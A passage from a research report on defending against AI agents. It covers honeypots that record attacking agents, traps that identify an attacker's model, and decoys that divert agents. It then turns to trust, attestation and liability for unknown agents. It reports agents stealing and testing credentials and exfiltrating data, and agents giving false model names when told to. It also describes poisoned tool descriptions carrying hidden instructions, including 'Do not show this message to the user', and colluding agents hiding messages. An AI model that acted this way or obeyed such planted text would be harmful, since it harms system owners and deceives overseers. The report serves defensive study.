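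MadPot, AWS's network of tens of thousands of decoys, has recorded better evidence of an attacking agent. Sugue (2026), in *AWS warns internet-exposed AI systems are top target*, reports that a visitor asked an MCP decoy for its tool list, which contained custom tools that no existing script would have been written to use. Within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, the visitor had picked out and used a tool that returned cloud credentials. It tested the credentials within ten seconds and carried out 94 actions in 12.7 minutes without a syntax error. It tried five ways of moving data out, switching to another when one failed.

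AWS assessed with moderate confidence that this was an autonomous agent. Its quick use of unfamiliar tools suggests it was neither a person nor a fixed script, although a script that searched tool descriptions for words such as "credentials" could have made the first choice just as fast. Such a script is a weaker explanation for the changes of method over the next twelve minutes.

Another visitor to an AWS decoy tried to write fake tool descriptions to attack agents that might use the server. The descriptions contained hidden instructions, such as sending passwords to an outside address, and the line "Do not show this message to the user." The visitor never registered the tools with the server and later deleted its files, so AWS thinks it was testing the method. No agent read the instructions. If an attacker completed this attack on a real server, the purchasing agent could receive a poisoned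 tool description from an honest provider.

### What the counts cannot show

Palisade's decoy recorded its first eight possible agents at a rate of about one per million attempts. The next 13 million or so attempts added six more, or about one per two million. These figures do not show that attacking agents became half as common.

The number of attempts is a poor measure of the number of attackers, since one ordinary program can try thousands of passwords, and more such programs would make agents look rarer. The count also includes only agents that followed a planted instruction, which newer models may do less often. In the contest described earlier, 13 frontier models followed between 0.5% and 8.5% of injected instructions. If those rates applied to visiting agents, 14 detections would correspond to between about 165 and 2,800 agents. This range is only illustrative, because the decoy gave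 each visitor several instructions, the contest used different attacks, and some of the 14 may have been people.

The 24 source addresses that exploited the MCP decoy could belong to fewer than 24 attackers, because one attacker can use more than one address. The thief with the fake crawler names, for example, used six machines.

Comparing different decoys is also risky. The rise from no MCP-specific attacks in 2025 to 24 exploiting sources in 2026 fits a growing interest in MCP, but it could partly reflect the later decoy having more tempting tools or a more visible address. Figures from a single network are better evidence of a trend. Sugue reports that MadPot recorded about 680,000 attempts to exploit known flaws in AI systems in the first quarter of 2026 and 6.2 million in the third, a ninefold rise, while attempts against all other technologies grew by about 80%. If AWS added AI decoys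 during the year, that would explain part of the rise. The figures count all attacks on AI systems, regardless of who or what carried them out.

Decoys also mainly attract attackers who scan widely for easy targets. A thief who already knows which company's contracts to steal has no reason to visit a stranger's decoy. *SoK: Honeypots & LLMs*, a survey by Bridges, Mitchell and colleagues, calls the result a "data desert", with plenty of crude attacks to study and almost no sophisticated ones. Skilled attackers can also recognise decoys and leave. One team cited in the survey found over 19,000 honeypots using just 20 signatures for the default responses of common honeypot software.

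The records can therefore show that a method is in use and how quickly an attack can come. For example, the median time before a new AI decoy on AWS's network receives its first AI-specific attack has fallen from 19.5 hours in 2024 to 107 minutes. The records can't show what share of attackers use agents or what share of agents are malicious.

### Designing a decoy and keeping it contained

Mittelsteadt and colleagues divide the design of an agent honeypot into four questions: how to attract agents, how to deceive them, what to gather from them and how to integrate the results into a company's defences.

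A decoy meant to attract attackers from the internet has to appear where they look for targets. An internal decoy belongs where an intruder would look but no employee needs to go. A decoy that imitates a common login service draws mostly routine scanning, whereas one that imitates an industrial control system might attract more capable attackers.

A decoy may arouse suspicion if it looks too easy to attack, or attract nobody if it looks too secure. Simple decoys imitate only the surface of a system, such as a login page, so they are cheap and fairly safe but easy to recognise. Decoys that run real software are more convincing and record more, but they cost more and are riskier. Attackers' software could also check for known signs of a decoy, and if a popular agent framework included such a check, everyone using the framework would have it. Honeytokens, such as fake passwords, are harder to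 recognise because a thief usually has to try a password to find out whether it is real.

Even so, in one experiment that Mittelsteadt and colleagues cite, all 120 security professionals who explored a network containing decoys interacted extensively with the decoys, including those the researchers had warned about them. The participants were human, so the result may not apply to AI agents.

If a company only wants a warning from its honeypot, recording the first tool call may be enough. To learn an attacker's methods, it has to let the attack continue. It can also plant instructions designed to identify the attacker's model, but these may make the attacker leave.

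A company could automatically block every address that connects to its honeypot, but attackers can exploit this. Mittelsteadt and colleagues mention a case in which attackers fed the web domains of legitimate security companies into research honeypots, and other operators then blocked those companies. This works much like a false complaint in a reputation system, except that the false evidence comes from a source that many defenders trust.

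Costs range from a few thousand dollars for a simple ready-made decoy to tens of millions for deployment across a large enterprise. For the company in the translation example, a decoy entry in a configuration file would probably be more useful than a public server, because it costs little and can reveal an intruder on the company's own computers.

A badly isolated decoy can also give attackers a way into the company's real systems, for example if it shares a network or a password with them. Four of the 24 attackers on the 2026 MCP decoy tried to leave its container, and the agent on AWS's decoy scheduled jobs to keep its access.

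Zeltser's decoy largely avoids this danger by returning fixed text. An operator who wants visitors to run real commands should give the decoy its own network and cloud account, leave no real credentials on it, and test from the inside what it can reach. Blocking all outgoing connections would be safest, but an attacker who can't download any tools may realise the server is a decoy. A visitor could use any connection the operator allows for realism to attack somebody else.

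## Identifying and diverting an attacking agent inside a decoy

The visitor that stole fake credentials from AWS's MCP decoy stayed for nearly 13 minutes. A visit that long gives a decoy's operator time to study the visitor and to keep it away from real systems. The operator may want to know whether the visitor is an AI agent, which model and harness it uses, and who controls it.

Knowing the model and harness doesn't reveal who is behind the attack, because many people can use the same software. ARTEX, an open-source framework that coordinates several attacking agents, came out in July 2026. *A Gingerbread House for LLM Agents* (Roh, Ryu and colleagues, 2026) reports that by late August both spies and criminals seeking money were using ARTEX.

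One attacker can also use several models. Unit 42 describes a Chinese-speaking attacker who ran the DeepSeek model in a harness called Hermes Agent and had set up Qwen and other models. Cybersecurity Dive adds that the same attacker tried Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents from Anthropic and OpenAI. Decoys that sorted visitors by model could have counted this attacker several times.

### Agent, script or person

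Reworr and Volkov's SSH decoy checks both whether a visitor follows planted instructions and how quickly it replies, because neither test is enough alone. One instruction told the visitor to run a secret command containing the name of the first US president, which a curious person could also do. Quick replies rule out most people but not ordinary scripts, most of which also replied within 1.7 seconds. The 1.7-second limit came from tests with GPT-4o, and a newer model that reasons for ten seconds before each command would look like a person by its reply times.

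Planted instructions have become less reliable because developers now train models to resist them. This training protects the purchasing agent from a poisoned Agent Card, but it also protects an attacking agent from instructions planted in a decoy.

*Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) tested five models as attackers on decoy MCP servers that contained an instruction to report the visitor's model to a certain address. In 30 runs, no agent gave its own model's name. The agents sent 27 reports, but these were empty or contained a placeholder or a false name that the instruction had suggested. The instruction could still show that a visitor was an agent, but it also exposed the decoy. The agents recognised the text as a prompt injection, and in 12 of the 21 runs that the researchers could assess, the agent then called the server a honeypot or a trap.

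### Asking for information in return for a fake reward

Researchers have several ways to identify the model or harness behind an agent, but most suit cooperative agents. *AgentTrace* (2026) gives an agent test tasks to check whether a service secretly runs a different model from the one it claims. A client could use such a test on a translation provider, but an attacker has no reason to take one. *Known By Their Actions* (2026) identifies models from how they browse a website, and assumes that the site's owner already knows the visitor is an agent. *Whose Agent Are You?* (2026) runs three open-source web agents on the same model, so that differences in their traffic come from their harnesses.

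A decoy's operator sees only the requests and commands that reach it. Pasquini and colleagues therefore built decoys that release a fake reward only after the visitor supplies revealing information. They call these decoys shibboleth traps, after the biblical story in which the way people pronounced a word revealed where they came from.

One trap is an MCP server that appears to hold keys and passwords for electricity substations. To open a session, the visitor must name the model it runs on. The server rejects obvious placeholders and the names of retired models. When the visitor asks for a substation's keys, the server first requests an operator's log entry, a risk assessment and a note on how to undo the planned change. It releases the fake keys once it accepts all three.

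These requests look routine to the agent. In the experiment with planted instructions, a version of the server that simply required the model's name got the correct name in 14 of 15 runs. No agent treated the request as hostile during the attack.

But agents often give false names before the true one. In the main experiment, 13 of the 15 models gave the name of an old Claude model at some point. An agent running on Grok 4.6 tried 69 different strings in one run. Pasquini and colleagues ignore any name on a list of common false names and accept the first plausible name that remains. This rule was right in 89% of runs, compared with 76% for accepting the first name an agent gave.

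If an agent gives no usable name, the system examines its writing. It splits each text into sequences of two to five characters and gives more weight to sequences that appear in few texts. It then averages the results for the visit and chooses the known model whose average is most similar. Researchers can add a new model by collecting a few sample visits. The method always chooses a known model, so it will mislabel an unfamiliar one.

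Harnesses have little effect on an agent's wording, so identifying them takes a different trap. This trap is a fake controller for a group of servers, and its log appears to leak three secrets. Some harnesses hide parts of such secrets before the model reads them, so the form in which the agent uses a secret narrows down the possible harnesses. Harnesses also have different time limits, so the controller leaves one request unanswered for 150 seconds and records when the agent gives up or moves on. It also records whether the agent sends a group of checks all at once or one by one.

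### How much one answer reveals

Pasquini and colleagues call each point at which a visitor must supply something a gate. A gate's discriminative power, δ, measures how differently attackers' software would respond there. It is the average total variation distance over all pairs of different configurations, where a configuration is a particular model in a particular harness. The total variation distance between two configurations is half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities of giving each possible answer. It is 0 if they give every answer with the same probability and 1 if their answers never overlap.

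Suppose model A mentions a backup in 80% of its log entries and model B does so in 30%. If the operator records only whether an entry mentions a backup, the distance is

½(|0.8 − 0.3| + |0.2 − 0.7|) = 0.5.

If the two models are equally common among visitors, the operator's best strategy is to guess A if the entry mentions a backup and B if it doesn't. This is right for 80% of A's entries and 70% of B's, so the operator identifies the model from a single entry 75% of the time. In general, the best possible accuracy for two equally likely models is (1 + distance)/2.

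More entries help. Three independent ones would raise the accuracy to 84%, although entries from a single visit are probably not independent.

A gate can fail to separate some pairs of models even when the average is high. On the SSH trap, for example, GLM-5.3-Flash sometimes left off "Flash" and gave its name as GLM-5.3.

Nobody knows the true probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from simulated attacks. Claude Opus 5 designed the traps, other agents attacked them, and a separate agent tried to sort the records by attacker. The researchers had the attacking agents interviewed afterwards about whether they had suspected a decoy. The results guided the next version of each trap.

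### Results, and what happened when agents hid their model

The main experiment used 15 models, three general-purpose harnesses and seven kinds of attack, such as collecting passwords or gaining lasting access. Claude Opus 5 also ran in Claude Code. A random guess would identify the model about 7% of the time.

| Trap | Declared name alone | Writing alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCP server | 88% | 36–45% | 90–91% |
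| A2A agent | 90% | 51–54% | 92% |
| SSH server | 84% | Not used | Not used |

The ranges depend on whether the system had seen the attacker's harness and type of task before. Most of the 90% accuracy comes from agents stating which model they run on, and analysing their writing adds only two or three percentage points.

In the harness test, the system correctly identified which of four harnesses the agent was using in 92% of runs. In 44% of runs it relied on its strongest evidence, and it was right every time. Most of the other runs depended on weaker clues. Claude Code ran only with Claude Opus 5, so the test can't fully separate the effects of that harness from those of the model.

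Pasquini and colleagues then told agents running on six of the models to give a false model name. The agents did so in 92% of runs, and the accuracy of declared names fell from 95% to 8%. Combining declared names with analysis of the agents' writing didn't help, because the system examined the writing only when it had no valid name for the model.

The agents' writing changed much less. The system identified the right model from writing alone in 77% of these runs, compared with 81% when the agents had no instruction to lie. Both figures are higher than those in the main experiment, probably because this test used fewer models and a single task that the system had already seen. The researchers also didn't ask the agents to disguise their writing.

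One proposed remedy is to accept a declared name only if the system has writing samples from that model. This raised the combined accuracy from 8% to 79%. But all three false names in the test belonged to models for which the system had no samples. An attacker that gave the name of a model with samples in the system would still deceive it.

### Keeping an attacker away from the real system

A decoy can also protect a real system by taking up an attacker's time. *Hacking Back the AI-Hacker* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese, 2024) presents Mantis, which plants instructions for an agent after the agent has broken into a decoy. One version sends the agent through endless fake folders and lists thousands at a time, which increases what the attacker pays for the model. Mantis worked in about 95% of tests against agents running mainly on GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Attacks on the real machine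 succeeded less than 3% of the time, compared with about 90% without Mantis.

Newer models are harder to distract with material prepared in advance. *AgentSnare* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) combined 13 such measures, including planted instructions, and the combination didn't reduce the number of successful attacks at all. Some later systems therefore adapt to what the attacker does.

AgentSnare builds a fake computer as the attacking agent explores it. When the agent opens a file that doesn't exist yet, a small language model writes one that fits the agent's earlier actions. A separate program checks that the new file is consistent with what the agent has already seen, then stores it so that the agent finds the same contents if it looks again. The real application stays available throughout, and AgentSnare is designed to make the fake computer more interesting to the agent than the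 real application.

Wang and colleagues tested it on 15 web applications with known flaws. Four models attacked each application three times, with up to 200 tool calls per attempt. On average, half of the attackers' calls went to the decoy. Agents also submitted evidence that they had succeeded, and 89.5% of these submissions were based on material from the decoy.

AgentTrap (Wang, Yu and Sun, 2026) is closer to a single fake web address beside the real one. It shows little sign of a weakness at first, and stronger signs only if the visitor keeps probing. It was less effective than AgentSnare, but the tests differed too much for a direct comparison. The attackers in AgentTrap's tests faced one application with a single flaw, which they nearly always exploited when there was no defence.

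Both systems leave the real application within the attacker's reach. Roh and colleagues built a system that instead moves the attacker to an isolated copy. Before any attack, a language model reads the application's source code, plans fake pages and credentials, and predicts where attackers are likely to probe. If a visitor uses one of the fakes or sends an attack to one of the predicted places, a router treats that visitor as a confirmed attacker and sends all of its new requests to the copy.

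| System and attacker | No defence | Decoys prepared in advance | Full system |
|---|---|---|---|
| AgentTrap: eight agents, two models each | 46 of 48 runs | 44 of 48 | 38 of 48 |
| AgentSnare: four models on 15 applications | 29 of 60 pairs | 29 of 60 | 0 of 60 |
| Isolated copy: Claude Opus 4.8 | 26 of 40 tasks | Not tested separately | 5 of 40 |
| Isolated copy: ARTEX | 20 of 40 tasks | Not tested separately | 0 of 40 |
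| Isolated copy: ARTEX on new tasks | 15 of 20 tasks | Not tested separately | 0 of 20 |

The table counts successful attacks on the real application. For AgentSnare, a pair counts as a success if any of the three attempts worked. Two other interactive decoys, Cowrie and HoneyLLMd, left 19 and 13 of AgentSnare's 60 pairs open to attack, respectively.

Two of the eight agents account for six of the eight attacks that AgentTrap prevented. With only three runs for each combination of agent and model, chance could explain some of the rest. AgentSnare's result of zero successful attacks is more impressive, but only 29 of the 60 pairs were vulnerable to begin with, and zero successes in 29 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

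In the first 40 tasks, the isolated copy protected the real application from ARTEX, which successfully attacked the copy 14 times but never the real application. Nine of those tasks had no valid run, mostly because the agent had used a forbidden web tool. The router usually confirmed ARTEX as an attacker within half a minute, after a median of six requests. However, an agent can reach the real application before the router confirms it. Claude Opus 4.8 successfully attacked the real application in four tasks and saw a real secret in another.

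Blocking confirmed attackers might have protected the application just as well as diverting them to the copy, because it would have cut off the same visitors at the same moment, but Roh and colleagues didn't test this. The copy does give the defender a longer record of the attack and can mislead the attacker. ARTEX reported planted secrets as genuine in 30 of 120 tasks, although Claude Opus 4.8 never did so in 80 runs.

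Routing was also easier than it would be on a public website, because the attacker used a separate entrance. On an ordinary site, an attacker that changed its address could start again as an unknown visitor, much like a provider that returns under a new name. A customer misclassified as an attacker would stay on the copy and might place orders that the company never receives. The researchers' harmless test visitor was never misclassified in 117 runs, but it only followed links and didn't log in, search or upload anything.

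### Testing a decoy against capable agents

An operator can measure how long attackers stay on a decoy, but a long visit means little if the attackers were incompetent. A low rate of decoy detection is equally uninformative if the attackers never consider that they might be on one. *Honeyval* (Vero, Kaczmarczyck and colleagues, 2026) addresses these problems with three tests based on 16 web applications.

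In the main test, an agent with a specific goal, such as changing an administrator's password, attacks a decoy that imitates one of the applications. The same agent also attacks real versions of the application, some with a flaw and some without. These attacks show whether the agent is a capable attacker and how often it mistakes a real application for a decoy. The third test sends the decoy ordinary requests to check that it answers them as the real application would.

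Google's Gemini CLI agent identified decoys more often than the other agents, but in the second test it also flagged real applications as decoys at a similarly high rate, so its verdicts gave little evidence of whether an application was a decoy.

Decoys run by language models received an average of 78.5 requests per attack, compared with 30.7 for decoys that followed fixed rules. The language-model decoys also cost less to run than most of the agents attacking them. Vero and colleagues then gave the decoys' models extra instructions.

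| Instructions to the decoy's model | Requests per attack | Attacks in which the agent detected the decoy | Ordinary tests passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitate the application | 78.5 | 24% | 84% |
| Also try to plant instructions for attacking agents | 49.1 | 50% | 62% |
| Also persuade the attacker that the application is secure | 101.9 | 45% | 84% |

Planting instructions made the decoys worse on all three measures, partly because the models also planted them in replies to harmless requests. Persuasion kept attackers busy for longer but made them more likely to detect the decoy. This trade-off may suit an operator who wants to study an attacker's methods better than one who wants to reuse the decoy.

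Honeyval doesn't measure how well a decoy protects a real system, because its main test has no real target that the attacker could choose instead.

### False clues and unfamiliar attackers

Agents can learn to recognise decoys. Pasquini and colleagues report that one attacking agent correctly identified 97% of a set of open-source decoys after receiving instructions on recognising them, compared with 19% without the instructions. AgentSnare performed well when its developers tested it against that agent, but the test was small because the agent broke into only three of the 15 applications even when they were undefended.

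Attackers who plant false evidence in decoys can frame a competitor as well as get innocent companies blocked. An attacker could give the competitor's company name as its own or leave the competitor's address in a file. If the attacker switches to the model that the competitor uses, even an accurate analysis of the attacker's writing will support the false accusation. Some evidence is harder to fake, such as how the attacker's harness handles a delayed request, but an attacker who knows which harness the competitor uses can install the same one.

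Laboratory attackers may also differ from real ones. The shibboleth trap experiments included few proprietary models, because the most capable ones refused to carry out attacks. Real attacks can mix agents with people. In the campaign that Unit 42 describes, the agent searched for targets and started attacks on its own, but the confirmed damage came from manual work. A decoy might therefore record a mix of an agent's choices and a person's.

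A small public deployment of the shibboleth traps has recorded some real attacks. It identified one attacker as DeepSeek-V4.1 running in DeepSeek's own harness, neither of which was in the laboratory tests. Outside the laboratory, though, an operator can rarely verify such an identification.

### Striking back

Some decoys also attack the attacker. One version of Mantis persuades the agent to run a command that gives the defender control of the attacker's machine. AgentTrap tries to make the agent hand over its API key, the password it uses to pay for its language model. AgentTrap obtained the key in 9 of 48 runs (18.8%), and all 9 involved the same two of the eight agents.

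The failures also suggest how an honest agent can protect its own keys. Some of the Claude-based agents recognised the request as an attempt to steal a credential and refused. An agent called Strix ran its attack tools in a sandbox that couldn't reach the key, so it couldn't have disclosed the key even if the model had agreed to.

Taking over another person's computer without permission is illegal in many countries, even in response to an attack. Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and Ateniese acknowledged the legal and ethical problems and limited their experiments to isolated machines. The later paper on shibboleth traps says such methods are not generally applicable because they could count as hacking back.

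A defender who strikes back might also harm the wrong person. An attacker may be working from a computer that belongs to an earlier victim, or using a stolen key to pay for its model, as happened after an attacker stole AWS credentials from an MCP decoy in 2026. If a planted instruction had led the purchasing agent to a decoy, striking back would harm the company that owns the agent. Wasting an intruder's time inside the defender's own system avoids most of these problems.

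### Whether a decoy's evidence should count against a provider

Suppose a decoy records an attack and identifies the attacker's model and harness, and the translation provider uses the same combination. This match is very weak evidence against the provider. If a registry lists 2,000 providers, one of which is the attacker, and 100 use this combination, the chance that this provider is responsible is only 1%, even if the identification is perfect. The attacker may also not be in the registry.

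A marketplace would need evidence that the visitor was the provider's agent and did something harmful before it could fairly lower the provider's reputation. Contacting a public decoy does not prove either.

A cryptographic signature could link the visit to the provider's key, but it would have to cover the harmful request itself. If the agent signed only a random number when it connected, a dishonest decoy operator could invent the rest of the record. Deliberate attackers have little reason to sign requests with a key they want to keep using, so signed attacks would probably come mostly from careless attackers and hijacked honest agents. If an honest agent had been hijacked, the marketplace could suspend it until the provider fixed it, without recording the provider as a fraud.

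The fake password in a test contract, suggested earlier, can give a more direct link. If somebody tries it, that would justify lowering the translator's confidentiality score, but not accusing the translator of selling the contract. The customer could also have tried the password to frame the translator. A marketplace could guard against this by adding the password after the customer submits the contract and recording who received it.

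Other clients can judge such a complaint better if it includes how the marketplace obtained the evidence, as the entries in AgentReputation's records do. The translator should also have a chance to respond before it loses its stake, because the leak might have come from a company that stores its files.

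## How much to entrust to an agent from an unknown provider

A translation agent that launched yesterday has no complaints against it and no satisfied customers. If every client waits for another to try it first, it will never build a record. This is the cold-start problem, and whitewashing makes it worse for honest newcomers.

Chishti and colleagues suggest that newcomers could deposit more money, do their first jobs in a sandbox or complete demonstration tasks, but they leave the right balance to future experiments. Until then, a client has to weigh the evidence it can get against the possible loss and the cost of checking.

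### Six grounds for trust

*Inter-Agent Trust Models* (Hu and Rong, 2025) sorts the grounds for trusting an agent into six kinds. The table applies them to a new translation agent.

| Ground | What the agent can offer | What that tells the company |
|---|---|---|
| Brief (a signed credential) | A certificate from a translators' association | The agent met a standard on a certain date |
| Claim | Its Agent Card | What the provider wants clients to believe |
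| Proof | A signature, or evidence from trusted hardware | Which key signed a message, or which program ran |
| Stake | A deposit | The provider loses money if somebody proves misconduct |
| Reputation | Nothing yet | Nothing |
| Constraint | Work on one contract with the names and prices removed | How much harm the agent could do, whatever its intentions |

Constraint is the only ground that requires no knowledge of the agent, and Hu and Rong call it a substitute for trust rather than a measure of it. They conclude that no single ground is enough, and they advise "start trustless, then relax", which means assuming nothing about the agent at first and adding only the assumptions the task needs.

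For actions that could do serious harm, they would rely mainly on proof and stake. This works better for some jobs than for others. A client can test a computer program by running it, but nobody can prove mathematically that an English contract means the same as the Portuguese one. Somebody who reads both languages would have to check the translation even to decide whether to take the translator's deposit.

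### When a trial is worth the money

Suppose the company's trusted translator charges €100 per contract and the unknown agent charges €60. The company estimates a 2% chance that the agent is dishonest, close to the share of malicious skills in Snyk's sample. A dishonest agent falsifies a clause in every contract, and the company loses *L* euros if it relies on the falsified translation. A second translator charges €25 to check the important clauses and catches 90% of falsifications.

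Compared with using the trusted translator, the company can expect to gain

40 − 0.02L without the check, and

15 − 0.002L with it.

| Loss if the agent cheats | Expected gain without a check | Expected gain with a check | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| €500 | €30 | €14 | The new agent, unchecked |
| €3,000 | −€20 | €9 | The new agent, checked |
| €20,000 | −€360 | −€25 | The trusted translator |

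Checking becomes worthwhile when the possible loss reaches about €1,400. Above €7,500, the company should use the trusted translator. (The formulas leave out the cost of redoing rejected translations, which averages about €2 a job and would lower the second threshold somewhat.)

A trial could make later checks unnecessary. The company might send the agent an old contract that it already has a good translation of. This costs €70 (the €60 fee and €10 of staff time) and produces no translation the company needs. If the trial catches 90% of dishonest agents, the chance that an agent which passes is dishonest falls from 2% to 0.2%. A contract with €3,000 at stake is then worth about €34 unchecked, instead of €9 with a check. The trial pays for itself after three such contracts, but loses money if the company has only one.

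A small real job is a cheaper trial. If the company checks a contract with only €500 at stake, it gives up €16 of expected gain, gets a translation it needs and learns just as much. The saving on the next €3,000 contract more than covers the €16.

By the same arithmetic, once the agent has passed, the company could send it unchecked contracts with almost €20,000 at stake and still expect a net gain. This conclusion holds only if dishonest agents cheat during trials.

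### Graduated authority and the patient cheat

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes "graduated authority". An agent that has earned little trust faces mandatory oversight and caps on the value of its transactions, while one with a strong reputation works with little intervention. The limits also depend on whether the client can verify the result and undo the action. The company might first use the new translator for documents that staff only read, then for contracts it can cancel, and only later for binding orders.

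An agent can also lose authority it has been given. Tomašev and colleagues propose automatically cancelling an agent's permissions if its reputation suddenly drops or a monitor flags its behaviour. Hu and Rong propose putting an agent back on probation after its model or owner changes.

The simplest schedule raises the limit after each good job. Suppose the company starts at €500 and doubles the limit each time, so that the seventh contract has €32,000 at stake. A patient cheat translates six contracts faithfully and falsifies the seventh. Over the seven jobs the company saves €280 in fees but faces a 2% chance of losing €32,000, an expected loss of €640. On average, it would have been €360 better off staying with the trusted translator.

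After six good jobs, the chance that the agent is dishonest is still 2%, because an honest agent and a patient cheat would both have passed. Hu and Rong call the cheat's tactic "reputation milking", and Tomašev and colleagues warn that an agent can inflate its record by accepting only easy, low-risk work.

A better schedule considers what the provider stands to lose. Suppose the provider expects €1,000 of future profit from the company, and a supplier offers it a bribe of *B* euros to falsify one contract. The company checks a randomly chosen share *r* of all jobs. A check that catches the falsification costs the provider both the bribe and the future profit. Cheating therefore doesn't pay if

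B < 0.9r(B + 1,000).

For a bribe of €500, the company needs to check 37% of jobs, at an average cost of about €9 each. For €5,000 it needs to check 93%. Above €9,000, even checking every job isn't enough, because one falsification in ten gets through. The company then needs a deposit, a better check or a translator with more to lose.

The agent's past record matters in this formula only through the future business it brings in. Checking has to increase with the stakes, whereas the doubling schedule relaxes it just when the temptation is greatest. The formula also assumes that the provider responds to incentives, but one that expects to close next month or wants to damage the company has no future profit to protect.

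Hu and Rong's scheme sorts actions into four tiers by the harm they could cause. For reading and drafting, an agent's description of itself may be enough. Small, reversible payments require signed instructions and perhaps a small bond. Actions with serious consequences require fresh evidence every time and a deposit that matches the worst possible loss. In life-critical work, people approve the agent's actions and an organisation accepts liability. At the higher tiers, a good reputation can help an agent get chosen, but it never replaces the other safeguards. This is the right rule because a malicious agent can build an excellent reputation and then cheat when the stakes are high.

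Tomašev and colleagues note that the overhead of the safeguards can exceed the value of a small enough task. They also warn that people who receive too many requests for approval start approving them without looking. They want a minimum level of safety that competition on price can't remove, so that safety doesn't become a luxury only wealthy clients can afford.

None of these schedules protects confidentiality, so the company should keep limiting what the agent receives from the first job to the last.

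### What attestation can prove

The trusted hardware discussed under sandboxes can provide evidence about an unknown agent that doesn't depend on its history. In remote attestation, the hardware signs a statement that accompanies each reply to a client and contains a fingerprint of the program's code and another of the request and reply. The client checks the signature and compares the code's fingerprint with one computed from the published source. The client still has to trust whoever runs the attestation service, usually a chip maker or a cloud company.

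*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (Jin, Duan and colleagues, 2026) uses this method to prove that an agent's replies passed through a particular open-source safety filter. The filter is part of a public program that loads the provider's private agent only after the hardware has taken the fingerprint. The program then passes all the agent's inputs and outputs through the filter, so the client can verify the filter without seeing the provider's prompts.

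The researchers tried altering the filter, the signed statement and the reply, and verification failed in all 210 attempts, as it should. The agent took 34% longer on average. The server cost about 18 times as much as an ordinary one, but at $0.19 an hour, that is negligible for a €60 translation.

However, one of the filters Jin and colleagues used caught only 54% of unsafe content. As with public skill scanners, a dishonest provider can also keep testing harmful replies until one gets through. Jin and colleagues therefore warn developers not to advertise the method as proof of safety.

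A better filter wouldn't remove the underlying limit, which is that a harmful program gets as valid an attestation as an honest one. Hu and Rong write that proofs "guarantee integrity, not alignment", and *AI Identity* (2026) points out that audit logs can't verify an agent's intent either.

If the code is private, the client learns even less, because the fingerprint of an unknown program shows only that some program ran. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a possible remedy, in which a language model audits the private code and the provider publishes the result with the code's fingerprint. The client can then check that the audited program is the one it is dealing with. But the auditing model can make the same mistakes as the models that scan skills.

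Agents are also harder to attest than ordinary programs because their abilities can change while their code stays the same. *Governing Dynamic Capabilities* (Zhou, 2026) describes an agent certified to write and test code that later adds a web browser from a plugin marketplace. The old certificate remains valid. Zhou calls this silent capability escalation and proposes certificates that cover the model, every tool and every permission. A change to any of these would invalidate the certificate until a person or organisation approved it again.

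This works well for open-source tools, because the certificate can include a fingerprint of their code. For closed-source tools, the certificate covers only the public description, such as the name, version and input format. If the translator relies on a remote glossary service, the service's owner can change what it returns without affecting the certificate.

The language model is usually a remote service too. In Jin and colleagues' experiments, the agent called its model over the internet, so the attestation could show which service the program contacted but not what happened there. *VET Your Agent* (2025) compares cryptographic proofs, trusted hardware and repeating the computation elsewhere, and finds none sufficient for such agents. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) regards attesting an agent's actions as a significant engineering problem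 even when the provider runs its own model, partly because the models need so much memory and their output varies.

Instead of using special hardware, Zhou proposes replaying some of the agent's past jobs with the declared model and comparing the results. If *n* randomly chosen jobs all match, we can be 95% confident that the agent departs from the declared model in at most 1 − 0.05^(1/n) of its jobs, or about 3% for 100 matches. Replay is less precise with some models than with others because the same input doesn't always produce the same output. The bound fails if the provider can tell which jobs the company will replay.

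Finally, the purchasing agent has to distinguish an attestation from a claim to have one. *Security awareness in LLM agents* (2026) points out that a model learns about the security of its surroundings only through text in its input. Some models might therefore accept a translator's claim that "I run on trusted hardware" without proof. The harness, rather than the model, should verify the attestation's signature and block the contract if the check fails.

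### Hidden models and hidden owners

Jin and colleagues think it is unrealistic to make providers reveal their prompts, because prompts are trade secrets. Zhou wants every identity to cover the complete list of an agent's tools, but accepts that clients don't need to see the whole list. An agent could use a suitable type of signature to prove one fact from its certificate, such as that it has no payment tool, and keep the rest private.

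Secrecy also weakens the company's own checks. If the second translator runs on the same model as the first, both may misread the same clause, and the company will take their agreement as confirmation.

The two translators might even have the same owner. In *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security*, Schroeder de Witt (2025) describes how colluding agents can hide messages in ordinary-looking text and divide an attack into steps that each seem harmless. He argues that securing agents one at a time can't deal with this, and that researchers need to study how agents interact.

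Chishti and colleagues propose choosing verifiers at random and having others cross-check important results. Tomašev and colleagues suggest, among other methods, rewarding verifiers who agree with the majority. Cross-checking and majority rewards both work only if most of the candidate verifiers are independent. If one group controls 30% of the candidates, a single random verifier will belong to it 30% of the time, and it will have a majority among three random verifiers 22% of the time. If the group controls 60%, using three verifiers instead of one raises those odds from 60% to 65%. Identities are so easy to create that a group could easily reach 60% of an open list.

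### Blame along a chain of agents

Suppose the translator passes the cancellation clause to a legal-terminology agent, which returns the wrong notice period. The purchasing agent has no record of the terminology agent and no contract with it.

Tomašev and colleagues propose that responsibility follow the contracts. The company would hold the translator liable for the whole job, and the translator would seek compensation from its subcontractor. The translator would also supply signed evidence that it had checked the subcontractor's work. For long chains they propose "liability firebreaks", where an agent must either accept full liability for everything further down the chain or stop and ask the original client for new authority. They also warn against adding a human supervisor who has no real control and is there only to take the blame.

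This gives the company one party to claim compensation from, but the claim is worth little if that party is an anonymous developer with almost no money. A firebreak therefore needs a deposit, insurance or a solvent company behind it.

Zhou concentrates on establishing what happened. In his design, both sides sign a record of each exchange, and each record includes a fingerprint of the previous one, so nobody can alter the history undetected. He also proves that a single unverifiable agent in the middle of a chain breaks the verification of every agent after it. Providers have commercial reasons to leave such gaps. For example, a translator may not want its client to discover a cheaper subcontractor. Even when a chain has a clear rule about who pays, these gaps can leave nobody able to show who made the mistake.

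### Who keeps the records

A complaint about an altered notice period would convince other clients most easily if they could read the contract, but the company wants to keep it confidential. Chishti and colleagues discuss two technical compromises. Zero-knowledge proofs can establish a fact without revealing the data behind it, but they take extra computing power. Adding random noise to the data protects privacy but weakens the evidence.

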